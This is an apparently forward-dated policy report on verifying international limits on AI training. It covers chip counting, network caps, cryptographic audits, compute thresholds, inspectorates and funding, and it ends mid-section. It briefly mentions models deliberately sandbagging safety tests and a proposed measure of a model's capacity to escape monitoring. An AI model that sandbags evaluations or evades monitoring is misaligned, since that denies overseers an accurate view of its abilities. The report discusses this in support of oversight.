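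Even a perfect register of chips would not show inspectors who uses them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the data centres that secure America's lead in chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. A company can rent chips in another country without moving any of them, so cloud providers would also have to keep records of their customers.

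### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work on a forbidden project may report it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify developers' claims, and says that companies' self-reports cannot replace outside checks. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, because they have strong precedents and can cover almost any kind of claim. Governments could also set them up quickly.

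Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They think evidence from staff is too unreliable, and too hard to collect securely, for an agreement to depend on it alone. Employees of a secret military project may be too loyal or frightened to report it, and a disgruntled employee may make a false report. Future projects may also have fewer potential witnesses, because AI systems have begun to automate parts of their own development, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains.

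Outsiders based permanently at AI companies could help verify an agreement. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal processes comparable to what its own risk staff have. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors worked beside employees and questioned them, hiding an unapproved run would be like hiding a takeoff from air-traffic control. That comparison is fair for a declared data centre, but inspectors would not be present at an undeclared one.

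### Counting chips and limiting their connections

In the simplest inspection, a team visits a data centre, counts the chips, compares their identifiers with the register and looks for signs of tampering. The team can then leave cameras to record whether anyone removes a chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this possible with current technology. MIRI, which published their work, compares the visits to those under START in its 2026 *Summary* of that work. The host would bear much of the burden, because it would have to escort the inspectors and use managed access to shield unrelated work.

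A camera on the door doesn't show what the chips compute, but inspectors could limit training without reading any code by restricting the cables that connect the chips. During training, groups of chips constantly exchange *gradients*, long lists of numbers that specify how to adjust the model. Running a finished model (*inference*) mostly involves sending short pieces of text in and out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it.

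Rough figures suggest why capping the connections between groups of chips might prevent large training runs while letting each group run a model. A group that produces 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, needs to send 0.4 megabytes a second, so an inspector could cap its external connection at 10 megabytes a second and leave plenty of room. One full set of gradients for a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, is two million megabytes. Sending it through that connection would take more than two days, and training normally requires many thousands of such exchanges. A group could still train by itself, but 128 H100s would take about six years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

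Faster chips would shorten that time, and new training methods may need fewer or smaller exchanges. A bigger problem is *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model improves by practising tasks. Much of this stage is generating answers, which looks much like ordinary inference. The cap would also hamper legitimate training, so operators could use it only on chips they set aside to run finished models.

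### Location checks built into chips

Timing a chip's replies to messages could help to prove where it is. Several servers in known places each send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away, and readings from several servers narrow down the area. The chip signs its replies with a secret digital key so that other devices can't reply in its place.

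The method requires no visits, but it reveals only a chip's general location, not what the chip is doing, and a disconnected chip doesn't reply at all. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness is the key, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Current chips were not designed to withstand attacks by a government's best engineers.

Harack and colleagues estimate that if a new security feature were added to chips, it would take several years for chips with that feature to make up a meaningful share of the world's compute. Adding the feature might also require help from rivals such as Nvidia and Huawei. Each government would worry that the other side's chips contained a hidden function, and engineers can't fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it.

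### Checking the work without seeing it

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices that attach to a data centre's network. These can be simple and made with older, less secret manufacturing methods, so both sides can inspect them. The devices would rely on a *cryptographic commitment*, in which a program turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash. An operator who hands over the hash today can keep the file private but can't substitute another one later without being caught.

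*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, explains how a check might proceed:

1. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between servers and produce hashes of it.
2. The inspecting side receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed computer system with no outside connection.
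5. That system confirms that the data match the hashes, tests whether the work was allowed and releases only an answer in an agreed form.

In this design, confidential data never leave the operator's site. Harack and colleagues instead propose running the tests in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. They describe producing the commitments with either network devices or *confidential computing*, a feature of some existing AI chips that keeps data private while proving which program processed them.

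Random sampling makes such checks surprisingly economical. Suppose a hidden run takes up a fraction f of all chip-hours and auditors repeat n randomly chosen chip-hours to see whether the records are true. If a repeat always exposes a false record, the chance of catching the run is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the country with a million chips, auditors who repeat 500 samples of the year's work have a 98% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁶ operations. Their chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ is only 33%, and they would need 5,000 repeats to raise it to 98%. Even 5,000 repeats would cover less than a millionth of the year's work. Sampling also cannot detect a run on unregistered chips.

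A mismatch could also be an innocent error, since a stray cosmic ray can flip a digit in a computer's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every error as a violation, but ignoring them all would let a violator blame its cheating on faulty equipment. The working draft therefore calls for tests to establish how often innocent errors occur, followed by agreed steps for investigating the remaining mismatches.

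Estimates of when the hardware could be ready vary. Harack and colleagues think that separate devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy, though they admit that many questions remain about covering all the traffic in large data centres. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one type of add-on device, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, in less than two years. They called mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order". David (in Somerville), who is not a specialist, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026. This doesn't refute the estimates, because they assumed a serious effort that governments have not made.

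### Safety tests and limits on use

If a treaty required safety tests, inspectors would first need to confirm that they had the right model. They could compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the one in use. They could also run the test inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Basic versions exist, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would resist a well-resourced state.

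A model can deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and MIRI notes that in 2026 AI's abilities were still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. Inspectors could therefore prove that a company had given the right test to the right model and still fail to detect a dangerous ability. Better hardware won't solve this, although MIRI thinks a slowdown in AI development might let evaluators catch up.

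The testing itself might not be a new burden everywhere. China already requires models to be registered and tested (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so an agreement could build on national systems. Foreign governments would still want evidence that the national regulator had done its job.

Limits on use are harder to check, because an approved model can do both permitted and forbidden work on the same chips. The working draft treats forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to detect, and assumes that a system able to catch it could also catch secret training. Inspectors would also have to know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping models in a few closely monitored data centres with strong protection against theft. That would be impossible once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

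AI in phones, vehicles and weapons is even harder to check. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states would have only a limited ability to verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons. The devices move around, and armies don't want rivals to examine them.

### Using inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but they think many agreements could be verified even if governments need them very soon. This is possible because physical access can often replace missing technology. Cameras and guards can confirm that chips have stayed in a building long before chips have a built-in way to prove it. Inspectors can check the cables directly, and if they briefly see samples of a data centre's code, they can learn its normal pattern of power use and then monitor that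 power use from outside.

The working draft also relies on physical access. Its author doubts that anyone will soon be able to build hardware that reveals every attempt by a determined state to tamper with it, so cameras, sensors or guards would have to protect the verification devices for as long as they are in use.

The most drastic substitute is turning the data centres off. David (in Somerville) thinks a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutdowns, confirmed by inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres switch back on. An idle data centre is easy to check because it draws little power. But a shutdown would also stop hospitals, banks and everyone else from using the models that run there.

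States therefore don't strictly need to wait for better technology before signing an agreement, but without it the host would have to admit more foreigners, reveal more secrets and perhaps give up more legitimate computing. Research into verification reduces these demands, and may matter most for states that would otherwise refuse to join.

### Protecting secrets

A training cluster may hold a company's most valuable methods and also do work for an intelligence agency. Daley draws three relevant warnings from the history of arms control: evidence of compliance tends to reveal secrets as well, better monitoring can also make spying easier, and politicians decide how much verification is enough.

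The first warning applies Coe and Vaynman's argument about transparency and security to compute. To check whether a run stayed under the threshold, inspectors may ask how many chips took part, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where the bottlenecks are. Daley compares AI clusters with missile silos and fermenters. A cluster is about as easy to recognise as a silo, but a silo has only one purpose, while a cluster has many uses, like a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons.

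Cryptography offers a partial solution. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. In the network design, the program might output only "compliant" or "not compliant".

Even such a small result can reveal something when it arrives every day for years. Daley also warns that AI makes these leaks worse. Analysts could combine compliance reports with power use, satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments. They could also store the reports and study them later with better AI. A host that expects this has another reason to limit the data it provides.

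Daley's main remedy is *filterability*, which means designing the system so that the host can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Outside experts would also test how much an adversary could learn by combining many reports. Daley concedes that some leakage is unavoidable, and that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a powerful state.

### Is any of this feasible?

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that treaties must cover that work too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification (2023)* argues that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable problems of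 checking AI that relies on thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those states managed with nuclear weapons.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that arms control is a poor model for AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapon that states can count and cap. It says states are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to handle. This is a good objection to a treaty limiting AI as a whole, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, because states can count chips and measure the power they use. Still, a state gives up more by complying when the technology is general-purpose, since limiting its training also limits products it wants for peaceful purposes.

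Small systems are a more practical problem. Harack and colleagues accept that if developers can train across many sites, an agreement has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They also note that the best graphics cards for gaming are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would need to regulate those cards or restrict what they can do. The optimists have a reasonable case that inspectors could one day check any given chip, but it is harder to tell whether an agreement would cover enough chips.

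Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which seem to correspond roughly to checks by people, cryptographic evidence and controls on the hardware. They say that the methods differ in maturity and that the three approaches are complementary. The approaches probably are complementary, because a state would find it harder to evade inspectors, network devices and whistleblowers together than any one of them.

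### Better algorithms and falling thresholds

The strongest recent evidence against a fixed compute threshold comes from the AI company Anthropic, which disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

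A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would therefore have missed most of a leading company's models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point about domestic law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most companies.

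Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would make a violation ten times harder to find. In the examples above, the violator would need 2,900 chips instead of 29,000 and 4 megawatts instead of 40, and auditors would have to repeat 5,000 chip-hours instead of 500. The threshold would then have to keep falling. If algorithms become a times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability after t years is

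C(t) = C(0) / aᵗ

A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years if efficiency triples every year, or in about 15 months if it rises sixfold every year.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on an online forum, calls Anthropic's figures bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that the disclosure covers "most" Claude models, so the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The reply weakens the argument but doesn't remove the problem. What only the largest runs can achieve this year, smaller ones may achieve later.

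One alternative is to limit a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. For a text of n words or word fragments, it is

L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A lower loss means better predictions. This measure captures improvements in algorithms as well as increases in compute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

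In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss useful for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might create new safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine measures of a finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI.

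Companies could also make a model score worse on the measure without making it less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think technical auditors would probably notice crude attempts if they could read the training code and data. The auditors might also train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. These checks would require much deeper access than counting chips, and it may not always be clear what counts as cheating.

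These measures also come later than a compute check. Inspectors can learn that a run is too large while it is still going on, but they can test the finished model only after training ends. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden run after somebody has copied the model, they learn of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. A sensible agreement might therefore use a low compute threshold to decide which runs inspectors watch, and tests of ability to decide what the developer may do next.

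Larsen and colleagues also argue that if a treaty capped only the models, researchers would keep finding better algorithms that nobody was allowed to use fully. If a state then left the agreement, or somebody stole the methods, progress could jump. A treaty might restrict the research too, but a new algorithm can begin as a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head, and neither would appear in a chip register. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, because the benefit of the delay could outweigh the harm from a later jump.

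Somebody would have to decide when to lower the threshold and how large a hidden run to tolerate. Daley's third warning applies here. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of the ban stressed how well this might work, supporters stressed how difficult it would be, and science alone could not settle which risk was acceptable. Critics of an AI agreement could similarly point to each new training method as a possible means of evasion.

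Daley suggests that governments, companies and independent scientists start testing verification systems together before negotiators harden their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent, and its work later shaped the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But that work took two decades, and at the rates above, a fixed compute threshold could be out of date in two years or less.

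## Who would inspect and who would pay under an AI agreement

A company might let a Swiss official read its training logs but refuse to let a Chinese one into the building, so the choice of inspectors limits what an AI agreement can check. The United States and China could inspect each other. The agreement's members could instead create an international body, or let each country's own regulator do the checking and have foreigners audit its work. The table roughly compares these options, based on how similar arrangements have worked elsewhere.

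| | US and China inspect each other | New international body | National regulators, audited abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months after signature | Probably several years | Quick where a regulator exists |
| Access | Potentially deep | Whatever all members will accept | Deep for the regulator, shallow for foreigners |
| Neutrality | None | Best of the three | Weak |
| Protection of secrets | A rival sees the site | Staff of many nationalities see it | Foreigners see mostly files |
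| Cost to small states | Nothing, but no say in the findings | Modest dues | A regulator, if they host large data centres |

### Rivals, an agency or national regulators

Two governments acting alone can start inspections soonest. INF inspections began in July 1988, less than seven months after the two sides signed the treaty. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention began more than four years after signature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that IAEA members did not agree on a model inspection agreement until thirteen years after the agency's founding. The paper proposes building an international AI agency in phases, with trial inspections of data centres only in the fifth phase and full inspections as a long-term goal.

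Rival states have also tended to give each other's inspectors the most access, because each side can demand whatever it is prepared to grant. Washington and Moscow had similar arsenals, but American companies have more chips and stronger models than Chinese ones. Chinese inspectors would therefore learn more from a visit than American inspectors would, so Washington might want tighter limits on access.

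Mutual inspection also leaves out data centres in other countries, where both American and Chinese companies use chips. The INF Treaty had a similar gap, since many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. Five countries there signed a separate agreement to admit Soviet inspectors. Governments could do the same for data centres, but small states might then host inspections without the right to see the findings.

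An international body would share its findings with every member, but it would have trouble keeping secrets. Scher and Thiergart see an extreme security risk in letting international inspectors view code, and a slightly smaller one if the access is temporary. An agency with staff from 50 countries also gives 50 governments a chance to recruit a staff member as a spy.

Such a body would not automatically be neutral, either. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a country with leading AI companies is a less trusted verifier, because it could go easy on its own companies or use inspections to spy on their rivals. The article recommends Australia, which has no such companies, as a contributor to a multilateral body, but concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Only a few countries, such as Switzerland, might both lack leading AI companies and seem neutral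 to Beijing.

Civil aviation works much like the third arrangement. Each country oversees its own airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization audits the national regulators. The United States also assesses foreign regulators itself, and bars airlines from starting new American routes if their home regulator fails. For AI, foreign auditors could read the regulator's files and repeat a sample of its checks, which would expose fewer secrets than a full inspection. But a government that ordered a secret training run would be very unlikely to let its regulator report it, so this arrangement suits rules for companies better than limits on states.

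It also requires a regulator whose methods outsiders can examine. In August 2026 the White House and the main AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but the White House kept the rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not know which companies the framework covered, who the evaluators were or what criteria they used. A foreign auditor would need all of this information before starting work.

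These arrangements can be combined, as in the treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The United States and China would lead it, and a joint technical body would work alongside each country's own verification. Both governments would receive the information unfiltered, so neither would have to worry that the body's staff had softened a finding. Secrecy rules would bar the staff from sharing companies' information with outsiders, but the two governments would still see it.

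If an agreement had to work within a year or two, mutual inspection would be the most realistic choice, with national regulators supplying much of the data. An international body could take over some of the work later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to create that body from the start because they think bilateral exchanges will not be enough now that AI is global. They do not want to give the job to the IAEA.

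### Monitoring first, with automatic challenges

Under their design, a Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and data that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites when the network detected an anomaly or a member asked, and would also routinely visit the most important data centres. Some anomalies in compute use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

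No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the automatic trigger is meant to fix this problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to request such inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. The great powers themselves might be the most likely suspects under an AI agreement.

That is also why those powers may reject the trigger. They own most of the chips, so most alarms would be about them. Governments also want to be able to overlook a violation. In the 2000s the United States decided not to object to Russia's RS-24 missile because it didn't want a quarrel, and an automatic system would have started one anyway.

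False alarms would add to their reluctance. Suppose the network assesses 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flags 1% of them. It would order about 120 needless challenge inspections a year, half the number of industry inspections the OPCW plans for 2027. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would cut the number to 12, but a less sensitive alarm would probably miss more real violations. Somebody has to choose the false-alarm rate, which the paper leaves for later work. That choice would be political, much like the choice of which countries the IAEA inspects most, which Russia disputed between 2012 and 2014.

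A state could also stop sharing the data it volunteers. The agreement would have to treat missing data as an anomaly, or a violator could avoid triggering an alarm by sending nothing.

States might accept a weaker trigger. An alarm could first lead to a private question, and an unsatisfactory answer could lead to a visit to a declared site under an agreed yearly quota. States have long accepted quotas of visits to declared sites without a stated reason, and governments would still control any formal accusation. The extra step would cause delay, which matters if a violator could finish a training run and copy the model in the meantime. This approach would also do little about undeclared sites, where challenge inspections are most useful.

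### Finding and keeping inspectors

An AI inspectorate would have to recruit from an industry that pays far better. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most arms control specialists have few private employers to choose from, but AI companies would want to hire good AI inspectors.

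The pay gap matters less for jobs a technician can do, such as counting chips, comparing serial numbers and checking cables. Reading training code, or judging whether a safety test was thorough, requires someone who could have worked at the company. Suppose the body employs 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW. At OPCW pay, their salaries would cost $8–13 million a year. If 20 of them were engineers paid at the bottom of the industry's range, the total would be $16–20 million, and at the top it would be $66–70 million. The body could probably afford the 20 engineers at the lower rate, but it might struggle to justify to its members why they earned four times as much as their colleagues.

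The European Union has already had trouble hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether the EU's AI Office, which enforces its AI law, has enough expertise, especially compared with specialised private organisations. The paper adds that member states' national authorities need skilled people too, so an international inspectorate would compete for staff with governments as well as companies.

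Secondment would ease the problem. National AI institutes or companies could lend experts for a year or two while continuing to pay them. But a seconded expert may favour their home employer or bring a rival's methods back to it. The usual remedy is to bar inspectors from checking a former employer or its competitors, make them sell their shares, and require a waiting period before they return to the industry. These rules make recruitment harder. An engineer who leaves a $500,000 job for three years at $130,000, and then has to wait a year without pay, gives up about $1.6 million.

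The body could pay people during the waiting period. It could also let company experts design tests and train inspectors without visiting a competitor.

Inspectors' skills would go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but that rules for inspecting AI would need constant revision because AI's abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A seven-year term, the OPCW's limit, would span three to 14 such cycles. If inspectors needed a month of retraining in each cycle, retraining would take up 4% to 17% of their time. The researchers also blame the OPCW's limit for a brain drain and advise an AI body to learn from it.

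Members also could not ratify a new treaty every year. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers by holding a two-thirds vote, and the result binds everyone. An AI agreement could let members change inspection rules the same way, although the United States and China would probably want a veto over any change that gave inspectors more access.

Trial inspections would provide training before a treaty exists. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, and the Lowy Institute suggests that the Australian government support voluntary pilots in which operators install monitoring equipment and admit researchers. Early research suggests that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing, but this still needs testing in working data centres. Australia's AI Safety Institute has no explicit mandate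 for verification. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about US$5 million a year, which would pay only ten engineers at the bottom of the industry's range.

### Sharing the bill

If members paid assessed contributions on a scale like the UN's, the United States would owe about $22 million of every $100 million the inspectorate spent in a year, China about $20 million, and the smallest states $1,000 each. Supporters can argue that everyone benefits from preventing an AI disaster and that members who pay have a stake in the findings. A state with no AI industry might object to paying for the supervision of other countries' industries. The inspectorate would also get over two-fifths of its money from the two states it mainly inspects, and existing inspectorates suffer when large members pay late.

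Billing states according to their compute would put the cost on those that create the inspection work. If the United States had 70% of the world's AI chips and China 15% (illustrative shares), they would owe $70 million and $15 million of a $100 million budget. Small states would pay almost nothing. However, the inspectorate could hardly survive a year without the US payment, and the United States would expect influence to match its share. States would also have a reason to declare fewer chips than they have, and they could argue over who should pay for American-owned chips in the Gulf.

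The remaining option is to charge companies. An annual cost of $100 million, spread over ten million registered chips, comes to $10 per chip, a tiny sum for hardware that costs about $40,000 each. The companies that profit from the technology would then fund the checks instead of taxpayers. Companies could object that they would be paying for a diplomatic agreement that benefits everyone, and that competitors in countries outside the agreement would pay nothing. A flat fee per inspection would also burden small companies more than large ones.

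Critics worry that inspectors would depend on the companies they inspect. The risk is greatest if a company can choose its inspector. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave many bad securities top ratings. American nuclear power companies pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through mandatory fees, but they can't switch to a more lenient regulator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that AI developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. That may be a reasonable start for domestic law, but under a treaty the inspectorate should choose the evaluator.

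A levy on chip sales might avoid several of these problems. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so the levy would be cheap to collect, and the payment records would help inspectors check the register. A levy of 0.1% on a $40,000 sale would raise $40, so five million sales a year would bring in $200 million. The money would still pass through governments that could withhold it, and revenue would shrink whenever chip sales fell. Members would also need a reserve or a small assessed contribution.

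### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

None of the main initiatives of late 2026 clearly provided for foreign inspectors.

| Initiative | Who would check | International checks |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Outside evaluators and boards | No, it covers American companies |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Independent experts | Possible, but undecided |
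| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Not specified | Asks for tools that would make them possible |
| Amodei's November proposals | Auditors and evaluators inside companies | Not in the proposed US law |
| SAFE AI Act (draft US bill) | Government evaluators inside companies | No, it is a domestic law |

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An incident channel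 lets a government report what has gone wrong but gives the other side no way to check.

*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, but that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Xi's remark is compatible with inspections but doesn't commit China to accepting any.

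Observers disagree about how far the talks could go. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, argues that the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety, and cites recent statements by the heads of AI laboratories in both. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, talent and military uses leaves the talks vulnerable to disputes about access and verification. The Carnegie Endowment recommends limited exchanges on emerging threats and on how to test models for dangerous abilities. These exchanges would not verify anything, but they could help the two countries agree on what counts as a good test, which their inspectors would later need to do.

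In the United States, the government has mostly relied on companies to police themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page text calls for four layers of checks, including assessments by outsiders and supervision by independent boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

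Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and beneficial use. The announcement doesn't specify who would appoint the experts or whether they could cross borders. Britain is offering other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which could be the start of a shared inspectorate.

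*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain is a doubtful one by the Lowy Institute's test, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

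Over 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Amodo explains that they asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress wants the US to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. Some signatories might accept lower pay to do the checking, which is mildly encouraging for recruitment.

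Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Evaluators with the same access as employees could later report to an international body, but his outline is for a national law.

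Three major proposals from members of Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If it passed, the United States would have a regulator that foreigners could audit. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

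Critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) favours regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If the danger is that large companies will use the rules to shut out small ones, the rules should apply only above a high threshold. Governments should choose the inspectors if the danger is that companies will go easy on themselves.

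The other main objection is that a state could lose its advantage. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the United States could start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later, because slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to draw on. That would reduce the risk of moving first but not remove it, since Chinese companies also make their own advances.

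China has the opposite worry, that an agreement capping training could preserve the American lead if American export controls still limited China's supply of chips. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for more chips in return for admitting inspectors, but Amodei's plan rules out that trade.

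## A worked budget for checking an AI agreement

On the assumptions below, checking an AI agreement that covered about 300 large data centres would cost roughly $630 million a year. Nobody has run such a system, so many of the inputs are guesses. The least certain input is the number of sites, which can change the total by a factor of ten or more.

### How many sites there are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, permits and company statements, listed 99 large AI data centres in late November 2026. Together, their computing equipment can draw up to 15.7 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these sites hold about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be from 30% to 79%.

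A round guess of 150 sites therefore looks too low for an agreement meant to cover nearly all AI chips. If power use is proportional to computing capacity, the world's AI data centres can draw about 34 gigawatts, and 18 of those are at sites missing from the list. The total number of sites depends on how big the missing ones are:

| Average size of a missing site | Missing sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|
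| 159 megawatts (the average of the listed sites) | 116 | 215 |
| 100 megawatts | 184 | 283 |
| 50 megawatts | 369 | 468 |
| 10 megawatts | 1,843 | 1,942 |

Epoch AI tries to list the largest sites first and warns that many under 100 megawatts could be missing, so the first row is probably too low. The base case uses 300 sites, close to the second row. Even if sites do average 100 megawatts, there could be anywhere from about 140 to 465 of them, because Epoch AI's coverage is uncertain.

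Any count will also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered only 13 sites, all American. The count has grown since then, and much of the increase reflects better coverage, but companies are also building fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

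### The base case

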